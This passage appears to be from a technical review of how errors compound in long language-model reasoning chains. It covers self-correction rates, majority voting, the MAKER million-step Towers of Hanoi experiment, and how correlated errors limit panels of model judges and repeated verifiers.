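Models often recover from an error without mentioning it. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models reached the right answer without mentioning the inserted error in 45% of continuations, corrected it openly in 27% and carried it through to a wrong answer in 28%. These figures depend on the scoring method, and a simple set of rules put the last group at 43%. Silent recoveries still count towards r, but searching for the word "wait" will miss them.

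Models may be less likely to correct an altered final result than an altered step. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) changed one digit in the results of a finished chain and gave the chain back to the model as its "previous thought". In one multiplication, DeepSeek-R1 wrote out the correct steps and then ended with the altered product. On six word problems, R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao adopted the altered digit, while o3-mini did not. This is a tiny test of older models, but it fits the finding by Nam and colleagues that models copy a wrong answer when the conversation already contains one. R1 no longer adopted the altered digit at all once Cui and colleagues told it to ignore its previous thinking and began its new reply with a statement to that effect.

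### The same error in two places

A model that fails to correct an error may lack the necessary knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui distinguishes the two by putting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continues. The measure compares how often the model reaches the right answer in each case:

gap = 1 − (success rate when the error is its own) / (success rate when the error is the user's).

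On average, 14 open models without reasoning training recovered from their "own" errors only about a third as often as from identical errors in a user's text, a gap of 64.5%. Tsui calls this a blind spot, but the figure is an average over many errors and doesn't mean that models always miss a particular kind. The gap was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, both commercial models.

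Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of the gap. With thinking mode off, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer after 12% of the errors in its own reply. Adding "Wait" raised this to 87%, slightly above the 84% it reached in thinking mode.

Adding "Wait" everywhere might not work as well. Tsui added it only where the text was known to be wrong, so the experiment measures c but not s. Reasoning models also gain less from it, probably because they already write such words. When von Recum and colleagues added "Wait" after a wrong step, recovery improved by less than one percentage point on average.

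The gap seems to come from the training data. Tsui counted words such as "wait", "however" and "hmm" in collections of example answers. In five collections used to train ordinary models, at least three-quarters of the examples contained none of these words. People who write example answers usually leave out their false starts. In two collections of output from reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one collection and 170 in the other.

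To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections, and the gap shrank by 76%. More than 98% of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics, yet the gap also shrank on mathematics problems, so the model had apparently learned to correct itself more generally. Reasoning models, which get far more of this kind of training, had little or no gap.

### Errors the models made themselves

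A natural error is one the model was likely enough to write on its own, which is usually not true of an inserted error, and it may look just as convincing on a second reading. Natural errors are also more likely to occur on problems that are difficult for the model.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) examined 15,200 chains from four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and no reasoning training. It concludes that the models' main weakness is failing to notice errors as they write. But even when the experimenters pointed out where the error was, the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems, so noticing errors is only part of the difficulty.

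Tsui also tested errors that models had made on their own and left uncorrected. When the models saw these errors in a user's message, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui can't tell whether they missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge or because they again failed to use it.

The 4% to 11% range underestimates how often models recover from their errors, because the sample contains only errors that the models had already failed to correct. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and corrects 90 of them as it writes. If it then catches one of the remaining ten in a user's text, Tsui's measure is 10%, although the model repaired 90% of its errors without help. Tests that use inserted errors are biased upward, since many of those errors are easy to spot.

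*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* avoids this selection by looking at all chains in which a judge found at least one failure. On some tests, reasoning models recovered two to three times as often as ordinary models. On a set of visual puzzles, 23% of the reasoning models' chains with a failure still ended in a right answer. Ordinary models did better on LogiQA2, a test of logical reading, at 24.5%, but its questions have four options, so guessing after a failure would give about the same rate.

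### The first answer and what follows it

Reasoning models often reach a complete answer and then keep checking it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often these checks fix mistakes. They collected 3,427 chains from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems and marked every line that gave an answer. Over 90% of the later checks left the answer unchanged, and mostly fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Han and colleagues found a similar pattern in a pilot study of four reasoning models, where more than 90% of revisions did not change whether the answer was right.

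These percentages make self-repair look worse than it is, because most first answers were right and most checks had nothing to fix. A fairer measure takes the number of wrong first answers that ended up right, subtracts the number of right answers that the checks made wrong, and divides the result by the number of wrong first answers. The accuracy of the first and final answers is enough to calculate this.

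| Model | First and final accuracy, MATH-500 | Net share of wrong answers fixed | First and final accuracy, AIME 2025 | Net share of wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 85.2%, 90.8% | 38% | 33.8%, 35.4% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.2%, 97.4% | 67% | 67.9%, 70.8% | 9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.9%, 93.9% | 33% | 74.5%, 77.0% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 95.2%, 98.4% | 67% | 85.8%, 86.2% | 3% |

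Across the eight models, checking fixed between about 30% and 67% of wrong first answers on MATH-500, the easiest of the five sets, and between 2% and 10% on AIME 2025, a much harder competition. The MATH-500 figures may be too high, because the program that extracted the answers got about 6% of them wrong. The models gave few wrong first answers on this set, so counting a misread answer as a corrected mistake would noticeably raise the percentage.

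The models also checked more where they needed it less. Qwen3-8B stated an answer about seven times per chain on MATH-500 and fewer than four times on AIME 2025. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) offer a reason for so much checking in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*. If training rewards only a right final answer, whatever the length of the chain, the model is never penalized for one more check, so no stopping point is best. In correct chains from four reasoning models, they could remove the last 61% to 93% of the steps and still get the right answer. They did not measure wrong chains, where further checks might have been useful.

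But cutting the checks short can lower accuracy. Kang and colleagues built a system that stopped Qwen3-8B after one or three answers, depending on the problem. It used 24.5% fewer tokens, but average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 81.8%, which means almost a fifth more wrong answers.

Training appears to improve first answers much more than later checks. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. The accuracy of first answers rose by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the contribution of later checks rose by only 0.3 and 0.1 points. Models trained on chains in which a check had fixed an error were no better at fixing wrong answers than models trained on chains whose checks had only confirmed a right answer.

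All of Kang and colleagues' training chains contained rechecking of some kind, while Tsui's model had seen hardly any. This may explain why their results seem to contradict Tsui's experiment, in which a few thousand examples with corrections made a large difference. A model may quickly pick up the habit of checking and still be unable to tell that a convincing answer is wrong.

### How high is the recovery rate?

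To estimate r, one also needs to know how many steps the model had in which to recover. If a share F of wrong chains recovers within n steps, then

r = 1 − (1 − F)^(1/n).

After its first answer, DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote about 2,200 more tokens on MATH-500 and 3,600 on AIME 2025. At 30 tokens per step, that is 73 and 119 steps, so the shares in the table correspond to a recovery rate, r, of about 1.5% per step on MATH-500 and 0.02% on AIME 2025. The rate is much higher for inserted errors. In the experiment by von Recum and colleagues, the burst of doubt ended within about five sentences and nearly all the chains recovered, which suggests an r of 20% or more.

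| Type of error | Models | Rough recovery rate per step | Error rate that would allow 90% long-run success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors, on problems the model can solve | Larger open reasoning models | 20% or more | 2% or more |
| Wrong first answers on MATH-500 | Eight reasoning models from 2025 | 0.3% to 3% | 0.03% to 0.4% |
| Wrong first answers on AIME 2025 | The same eight models | 0.02% to 0.25% | 0.003% to 0.03% |

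The last column uses the two-state model, in which 90% success requires r to be nine times ε. These are order-of-magnitude estimates at best. They use average lengths for all chains, but wrong chains may well be longer than correct ones. The AI models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

The lower two rows leave out every repair made before the first complete answer. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote nearly 12,000 tokens before reaching one, and any mistakes it corrected in those tokens helped its first answer but aren't counted as repairs. Better repair at this stage could explain part of why reinforcement learning improves first answers. The average r for all natural errors is therefore probably higher than in these rows, though nobody has measured it for a long chain.

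An average would also hide that models rarely correct errors that have survived to a complete answer on a hard problem, even though they seem to correct many slips within a few steps. The surviving errors matter more in long chains. In the earlier example, where 1% of errors were permanent, the chance of success fell below 50% after about 6,600 steps. With 10% permanent, it falls below 50% after only about 660.

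## Voting among repeated attempts

A model that has reached a wrong answer to a hard problem rarely corrects it in the same chain, but a fresh attempt might avoid the mistake. Voting takes advantage of this by sampling several attempts and keeping the most common result. A system can vote on final answers after every chain has finished, or on each step before starting the next. As the number of steps grows, voting on each step can keep working after voting on final answers has stopped working.

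### Voting on final answers

In 2022, Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, which takes a majority vote on the final answers of several reasoning chains. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), voting among 40 chains raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

The classical argument for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. It assumes that each juror independently has the same chance of choosing the right one of two verdicts. If that chance is above one half, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the jury grows. If jurors are right 60% of the time, a jury of 11 is right 75% of the time and a jury of 101 is right 98% of the time. If jurors are right only 40% of the time, these figures fall to 25% and 2%, so adding jurors makes the verdict less likely to be right.

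Most reasoning problems have more than two possible answers, so the right answer can win with less than half of the votes if it is more common than any single wrong answer. If each step has a 1% chance of error and chains never recover from errors, 37% of 100-step chains are right. If the most common wrong answer appears in 10% of chains, 20 attempts will contain about seven right answers and two of that wrong answer, so the right answer will usually win.

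At 1,000 steps, only one chain in 23,000 is right. Getting the right answer even twice would take about 46,000 attempts on average, and any wrong answer that came up more often than once in 23,000 attempts would get more votes.

If w is the share of chains that give the most common wrong answer, voting can work only while (1 − ε)^N is greater than w, which means

N < ln(w) / ln(1 − ε).

This is the horizon formula with w in place of the success rate. At ε = 1%, a single chain has a 50% horizon of 69 steps. Voting extends the limit to 229 steps if w is 10%, and to 458 steps if w is 1%. Voting therefore allows chains several times longer, but the share of correct chains still declines exponentially with length.

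### Why more samples stop helping

Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *When More Sampling Hurts* that voting converges to the model's most common answer. With enough samples, accuracy on each problem approaches 100% or 0%, depending on whether that answer is right. Average accuracy then levels off at the share of problems where the model's most common answer is right.

Accuracy can also rise and then fall as more attempts are put to a vote. Suppose a model answers a set of yes-or-no questions, and each attempt has a 90% chance of being right on half of them and a 40% chance on the other half. One attempt per question gives an average accuracy of 65%, and a majority vote among three gives 66%. But a vote among 21 gives only about 59%, and with unlimited votes the average falls to 50%. This happens because accuracy on the easier questions soon approaches 100%, while accuracy on the harder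 ones keeps falling toward zero.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found many such losses when two small models without reasoning training answered GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult four-option science questions. Voting over 64 samples raised average accuracy from 34% to 37% for one model and from 27% to 31% for the other, but it lowered expected accuracy on 57% and 66% of the questions, respectively. The averages rose because large gains on a few questions outweighed smaller losses on many. Some of the accuracy that voting removes on such a test is luck, since a model that usually picks the wrong option will sometimes pick the right one by chance.

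Agreement among samples was a poor guide to when voting would give the right answer. On the questions where the weaker model's samples agreed most, its most common answer was right only 29% of the time.

Stronger models have less to gain in percentage points. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% on MATH-500 with one attempt, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15. Loo concludes that 15 times the computation is hard to justify for 1.6 points. But the relative reduction in errors matters more for long tasks, and going from 98% to 99.6% removes four-fifths of the errors. That reduction rests on only a handful of problems, and a second model chose the most consistent answer instead of strictly counting votes. On the same test, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did best with about ten attempts and slightly worse with more than 15.

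Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, sampling eight answers per problem. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on, which makes wrong answers harder to outvote. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the chance of a match was 51% with reasoning and 38% without.

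But reasoning also reduced the number of problems on which the vote could fail. Fewer than half of the samples were right on 14% of problems with reasoning and 37% without. Across eight models on MATH-500, voting among eight samples instead of using one removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning models and ordinary models. On four other tests, it removed 16% of errors for reasoning models and 9% for the others. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to answers that seemed more confident, but none of 280 combinations of method, model and test reliably beat a plain vote.

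### Having the right answer and choosing it

The chance that at least one attempt is right keeps rising with more samples, as long as the model can produce the right answer. The accuracy of majority voting levels off much sooner, as Bay and Yearick show with other researchers' records of older Llama models. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, measured the gap between the two for three open reasoning models on 150 recent competition problems.

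| Models and problems | Attempts per problem | Vote is right | At least one attempt is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 10,000 | 87% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 256 | 45% | 88% |
| Three reasoning models, competition mathematics | 16 | 78% | 88% |

The last column includes lucky guesses, especially in the first row. In the second row, voting had nearly reached its limit by 64 attempts. The model gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems in that row, but the right answer won the vote on 45% because the wrong answers were scattered.

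In 43% of the cases where the reasoning models' vote was wrong, at least one sample had the right answer. Perfect selection among the samples would have fixed those cases, but not the other 57%. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) draws the same distinction more generally. More samples make the right answer more likely to appear, and better judging makes the system more likely to choose it, but neither helps if the model never produces it.

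Ma and Zhang then tested when to overrule a vote. They collected eight more results for each problem and changed the answer only if enough of them agreed on a different one. When the results came from further reasoning by the same model, the vote hardly ever changed. Running programs that the model wrote worked better. When at least five of the eight had to agree, programs corrected 2.8 wrong votes per 100 cases and overturned 0.7 right ones. Requiring six reduced the corrections to 2.6 and the overturned right votes to zero.

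Adding attempts by a stronger model also improved the weaker models' votes. But no combination clearly beat a vote among the stronger model's eight attempts alone, so including the weaker model's 16 attempts did not measurably improve the result.

### Losing correct work

Voting on final answers also wastes correct work. As *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* explains, one attempt may solve the first part of a problem and another the second, while neither solves both. Suppose a problem has ten parts and an attempt has a 30% chance of getting each part right. With five attempts, there is only a 0.003% chance that at least one gets all ten parts right, but a 16% chance that every part is right in at least one attempt. To use these partial results, a system has to choose the right result for each part before moving on to the next.

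### One move per call

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that votes on every step. The researchers tested it on Towers of Hanoi, the puzzle used in *The Illusion of Thinking*, with 20 disks. Reasoning models had already failed at about ten. The shortest solution for 20 disks has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

Each call to the model produces a single move. The prompt contains the rules, a procedure for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model writes down the next move and the resulting position. An ordinary program passes both to the next call and leaves out the reasoning that produced them.

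For each move, the program samples replies until one answer has k more votes than any other. It discards replies that reach 750 tokens without finishing or that don't follow the required format exactly, and samples again. Meyerson and colleagues chose not to repair badly formatted replies, because a formatting error often meant that the reasoning earlier in the reply was confused.

### How large a lead is enough?

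Let ε be the chance that a reply is wrong, given that it is not discarded. In the worst case, every wrong reply gives the same answer, so there are only two candidates. Each kept reply changes the right answer's lead by one, up with probability 1 − ε and down with probability ε, until the lead reaches k or −k.

Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, and swap the right and wrong votes. In the swapped sequence, the wrong answer wins. The original has exactly k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is ((1 − ε)/ε)^k times as likely as the swapped one. Since this is true of every winning sequence, it also gives the overall odds in favour of the right answer. The chance that a step is right is therefore

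1 / (1 + (ε/(1 − ε))^k).

If the voting at different steps is independent, the chance that all N steps are right is

P(N) = (1 + (ε/(1 − ε))^k)^(−N).

This is still LeCun's compounding formula, but with a much lower error rate. At ε = 0.1% and k = 3, the error rate after voting is about one in a billion. The table shows the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

| Error rate per reply (ε) | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 6 | k = 8 |
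|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 35% | 99.9% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| 1% | Almost 0% | 34% | 99% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| 10% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 14% | 98% |

Each extra vote of lead multiplies the number of steps the system can complete at a given reliability by about (1 − ε)/ε. At ε = 1%, that factor is 99, so a lead of five would be enough for 100 million steps at about 99% reliability. To keep the chance of failure below a small value δ, the lead has to be roughly

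k = ln(N/δ) / ln((1 − ε)/ε),

rounded up. The required lead therefore grows with the logarithm of N.

A step takes about k/(1 − 2ε) votes on average, which is 4.1 votes for ε = 1% and k = 4. A fixed number of votes per step would have to be nine to give the same reliability over a million steps. Stopping early saves votes because most steps produce no disagreement. The total number of calls grows in proportion to N × ln(N), only slightly faster than the number of steps, N, so this kind of correction is practical.

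### More steps per call

Meyerson and colleagues also calculated what happens if each call makes m moves instead of one. A reply is then fully correct with probability (1 − ε)^m. Most of the others contain errors in different places, so they rarely match each other and mostly go to waste. For the same lead k, the cost of the whole task is multiplied by

1 / (1 − ε)^(m − 1).

At ε = 1%, making ten moves per call costs about 9% more than making one. Making a hundred costs 2.7 times as much as making one, and making a thousand costs 23,000 times as much. The cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call, m, but the increase is small until m gets close to 1/ε.

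The formula alone is a reason to avoid very long calls, but not to limit every call to a single move. It ignores the need to repeat the instructions in every prompt, which favours somewhat longer calls. But it also assumes equal error rates in long and short calls, whereas in the running-total experiments models often became less accurate as their text grew. Short calls avoid this problem because each starts from a fresh prompt.

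### A million moves without an error

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on random samples of moves. Each model's error rate per move barely changed as they added disks, whereas error rates rise in long chains. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest errors, but gpt-4.1-mini, which has no reasoning training, was accurate enough and would cost thousands of dollars less over the full run. They calculated that requiring a lead of three votes would give gpt-4.1-mini at least a 95% chance of finishing without an error.

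The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Three votes decided most moves, and the number still undecided fell exponentially with further votes. The run shows that a long sequence of dependent model calls need not accumulate errors, although one success can't confirm a success rate of 95%.

One move took 18 rounds of voting. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top. In the two wrong replies that Meyerson and colleagues reproduce, the model treated the first disk in one list as the top one, so it moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. The two replies gave the same wrong move but different resulting positions, so they counted as different answers and split the votes for that move. When the researchers sampled more replies after the decision, the right answer's lead kept growing.

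A few moves like this could matter more than the average error rate. If the model is right only 60% of the time on one move and otherwise always makes the same mistake, voting until one answer leads by three votes selects the right answer 77% of the time, so that move alone would ruin 23% of runs. If the wrong answer were more common, requiring a larger lead would make failure more likely. The method therefore needs the right answer to be the most common one at every step, which a low average error rate doesn't guarantee.

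Discarding suspicious replies helped mainly with these difficult moves. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, and shorter ones about 0.1%. Long replies were too rare to affect the average error rate much. But if all moves had been equally difficult, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two moves in the whole run. This happened considerably more often when the program accepted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, and less often when it discarded both kinds.

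*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) interprets MAKER as a practical example of reliability theory, in which cross-checking small parts of a task keeps the error rate near zero even at great depth. MAKER has an advantage over von Neumann's majority gate because the program that counts its votes practically never fails.

### What the puzzle made easy

This experiment left out much of the difficulty of ordinary reasoning. Every prompt included a complete strategy: move the smallest disk clockwise on every other turn, and otherwise make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Meyerson and colleagues note that models often suggest this strategy themselves, but the experiment tested only whether the model could carry it out, which a short program could also do. The researchers chose the puzzle to test reliability over many steps, and they leave planning to future work.

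The researchers also knew in advance what counted as a step and the right answer to each one. This let them estimate ε from a sample and choose k before the full run. For a research problem, nobody knows in advance how many steps the solution will have, or whether the model will get the hardest one right often enough for voting to work.

The position of 20 disks fits in a short prompt and contains everything that matters about the earlier moves. Progress on a proof or a large program can rarely be summarized this way. If the system passes on too little, later calls lack information they need, but passing on the whole text loses the advantage of a short context.

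Finally, each move had one right answer in a fixed format, so a program could compare replies exactly. When a step has several right answers, as in the egg problem, an exact comparison would count them as competing answers. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether two replies mean the same thing, but it could also make mistakes.

### A case where voting barely helped

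Sinha and colleagues also tried voting at each turn of their running-total task, using Gemma3 12B. The model answered without written reasoning, and they took enough samples per turn to use about as many tokens as one answer with written reasoning. Voting only slightly increased the number of turns the model could complete. A single answer with written reasoning did much better, and so did a larger model without it.

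If the errors had been independent, voting should have helped far more. With an error rate of 5% per turn, a vote among five independent answers would reduce the error rate to about 0.1% and make the horizon more than 40 times as long. The small gain suggests that when the model was wrong, most of its samples gave the same wrong total.

Two differences from MAKER probably explain much of the contrast. Although gpt-4.1-mini isn't a reasoning model, it wrote out its working before each move, so its votes came from separate pieces of reasoning. MAKER also started every call with a fresh prompt, while Gemma's context kept the record of earlier turns. Once a wrong total won a vote, it was in the context for every later sample. Sinha and colleagues found that showing the model only its most recent turns helped more than voting did.

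### When nobody supplies the steps

Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt to extend MAKER to tasks whose steps aren't given in advance, using multiplication of large numbers. In this version, the model proposes several ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and combine their results. Further calls to the model vote on which split to use. The system repeats this for each part, down to a fixed depth, and solves the smallest parts directly. The model then proposes several combined solutions at each level, from the lowest up, and other calls vote on them.

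With gpt-4.1-mini in every role, accuracy rose as the researchers required more votes. The system solved all the test problems with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. A single call to the model scored well below that in both cases.

Voting works differently in the multiplication experiment than in the Hanoi experiment. Two sensible ways to split a multiplication may look nothing alike, so the votes come from calls that judge the proposals rather than from how often the model independently produced the same one. If the model tends to prefer a plausible but wrong split, adding judges will make it choose that split more reliably. Multiplication is also an easy test, because there is a standard way to break it up that the model has seen many times. With the depth fixed at five, each problem had at most a few dozen parts, far too few to test whether the required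 lead still grows only logarithmically with the number of steps when the model has to find the steps itself.

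## When errors are shared

Voting and repeated checking rely on errors being mostly independent. If two attempts go wrong for the same reason, the second adds almost nothing, so repetition helps less the more often errors coincide.

### Correlation and effective votes

Take two verdicts on the same item, each wrong with probability p. If they are independent, both are wrong with probability p². The correlation between their errors, c, measures how much more often they actually fail together:

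P(both wrong) = p² + c × p(1 − p).

At c = 0 the errors are independent, and at c = 1, whenever one verdict is wrong, the other is too. If p is 10%, both verdicts are wrong 1% of the time at c = 0 and about 5% of the time at c = 0.44.

Correlation also limits what a larger panel can add. The average of n independent verdicts has a variance proportional to 1/n. If every pair has correlation c, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)c, so the panel is as noisy as an independent panel with

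n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

members. This is the effective number of votes. For nine judges to be worth two independent ones, 9/(1 + 8c) must equal 2, which gives a c of about 0.44. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/c, so at this correlation even a thousand judges are worth only about 2.3.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured almost exactly these values. The judges were nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they had to pick the better of two responses, their errors had an average correlation of 0.440, so the panel was worth 1.99 votes. When they had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the correlation was 0.391 and the panel was worth 2.18 votes.

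On the sentence task, the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. In a simulation of independent judges with the same individual error rates, the majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with an expected 0.02% if the judges' errors were independent.

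The correct labels on that task were the majority view of 100 people, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But the correlation was just as high on the task of choosing a response, which has fixed answers. The effective number of votes describes the noise in an average and doesn't translate directly into accuracy. In three of Kohli's four tests, the best single judge was more accurate than the whole panel, although identifying that judge requires labelled answers.

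### Repeated checks and the odds

Correlation affects repeated checks differently from votes. Aksu's *Odds Law* is named after a rule for independent checks. As in the formula for accepted steps, passing a check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, where t and f are the shares of right and wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Passing k independent checks multiplies the odds by (t/f)^k.

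Suppose that half of all answers are right and that a verifier accepts every right answer and 30% of wrong ones. Each independent check multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is right by 1/0.3, or about 3.3. After five checks the odds are about 410 to 1, so 99.8% of the answers that pass all five are right. The error rate falls exponentially with the number of checks, so enough checks can make it as low as desired if the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

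*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) drops the assumption of independence. A verifier detects some wrong answers more easily than others, so f varies between them. Suppose that, out of every 100 wrong answers, 80 each have a 15% chance of being accepted and the other 20 each have a 90% chance. The first check still accepts 30 of the 100 on average, as before. But 18 of those 30 come from the group with the 90% chance, so the second check accepts 60% of the wrong answers that reach it, and the third accepts 83%.

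In general, the share of wrong answers that pass k checks is the average of f^k, which is larger than the average f raised to the power k. If p₀ is the share of answers that are right at the start, and the verifier never rejects a right answer, the share that are right after k checks is

p₀ / (p₀ + (1 − p₀) × average of f^k).

Han works out an example with an average f of 30% and a correlation of 0.3 between two verdicts on the same wrong answer:

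| Number of checks | Right answers among those accepted, if checks are independent | With correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

The first check works as well as it would if errors were independent, so testing only one check would not reveal the problem. After five checks, the real error rate is 20 times the predicted rate, and after ten it is about 3,000 times the predicted rate.

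When checks are correlated, the error rate in the example falls roughly as k^(−1.63) for large k, where k is the number of checks per step, instead of exponentially. A chain ten times as long then needs about four times as many checks per step, rather than the two or so extra checks it would need if they were independent. Long chains would still be possible, but the total work would grow roughly as N^1.6, where N is the length of the chain.

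### The ceiling set by a blind spot

The error rate can also stop falling altogether. Let b be the share of wrong answers that the verifier always accepts. As the number of checks grows, f^k goes to zero for every other wrong answer but stays at one for these. The average of f^k therefore approaches b, and the share of accepted answers that are right approaches

p₀ / (p₀ + (1 − p₀)b).

If half of the answers are right at the start and b is 10%, this ceiling is 91%, because no number of checks can multiply the odds that an answer is right by more than 1/b.

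Errors that the verifier can't detect can enter a chain at every step. If a model gets 5% of steps wrong (ε) and a tenth of those errors are in the verifier's blind spot (b), at least 0.52% of accepted steps are wrong. Even with unlimited checks, a 100-step chain is then flawless 59% of the time and a 1,000-step chain 0.5% of the time. Checking raises the length at which half of chains are flawless from about 14 steps to about 132. The compounding formula therefore still applies, with an error rate of roughly ε × b, unless the chain can recover from the error later.

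Blind spots are also hard to detect by repeating checks. Han simulated two verifiers, one that always accepted a tenth of the wrong answers and one that accepted the same tenth 97% of the time. The ceiling is 91% for the first and 100% for the second. The two were nearly indistinguishable with five verdicts per answer, and telling them apart took about 50.

### When more checks do harm

Real verifiers also reject some right answers, perhaps because the wording or method is unusual. If an answer must pass every check, each added check removes some of the remaining right answers, while the wrong answers that remain are increasingly those the verifier tends to accept. Another check helps only if it accepts the remaining right answers more often than the remaining wrong ones.

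In Han's example, the verifier accepts 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones on average, but few right answers are almost certain to pass. If there are equal numbers of right and wrong answers to start with, and an answer must pass every check, 69% of accepted answers are right after one check and 78.7% after five. After 20 checks, this share falls to 62%. Accepting answers that pass most checks would keep more of the right ones, but it would also let through any wrong answer that the verifier accepts more than half the time.

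Han has tested this mathematical model only on synthetic data. It assumes that repeated verdicts on one answer are independent given that answer's f, and the numbers above depend on assumed distributions of f. The general effect requires only that some errors are harder to catch than others, but nobody has yet fitted these curves to a real model and verifier.

### How often models fail together

There is more evidence on how often models share errors when they answer questions. A vote can still be right when some models fail on the same question if their wrong answers differ, as *Cognitive Cells* found on open-ended questions. When a check can only accept or reject, wrong verdicts can't differ, so any shared error lets a mistake through.

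When models answer multiple-choice questions wrong, they choose the same wrong answer far more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared dozens of models on HELM, a collection of benchmarks whose questions have three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3%, lower than the best single model's 90.5%.

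The problem seems to grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their accuracy. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three much newer models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, as judges of which of two responses is better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes counted for as much as 1.4 independent votes. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would make several accurate judges look wrong at once.

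Repeated samples from one model can also agree on a wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 samples per question from GPT-4.1, an older model without reasoning training, on the science questions of GPQA. In 77% of the sets, at least 80% of the samples gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those sets.

Knowing the correlation between every pair of models isn't enough to determine how often they all fail together. Suppose that three models are each wrong half the time and that every pair has a correlation of zero. If the number of wrong models is always zero or two, with each possible combination of wrong models equally likely, all three are never wrong together. If the number is always one or three, again with each combination equally likely, all three are wrong a quarter of the time.

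*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) therefore directly measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same problem. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the MATH-500 problems tested, about 2.5 times the share predicted from the pairwise correlations. Any method that selects one of the models' answers must fail on these problems. But that is only 17 problems, and some of them may be grading errors. In the study by Kang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-0528 alone missed only about eight of the full set of 500.

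### Shared errors in a long run and from a shared input

The million-step Towers of Hanoi run shows how a small test can miss shared errors. Before the run, Meyerson and colleagues had the model make the same 10,000 random moves twice, and no move went wrong both times. Yet in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict. The full run had a hundred times as many moves, so rare, difficult positions had more chances to appear.

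The votes also came from the same model and prompt, with a temperature of 0 for the first vote and 0.1 for the rest. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and both values are low. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each vote so that an unlucky wording doesn't affect every vote, but they did not test this.

A shared input can also make different models fail together. In *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, Zinner (2026) gave eight model services problems with planted errors in arithmetic, constraints, data extraction and tool use. All eight received the same error in one condition, while in the other each received an error drawn at random from the same pool. The services had to flag the error, replace it exactly and answer the problem.

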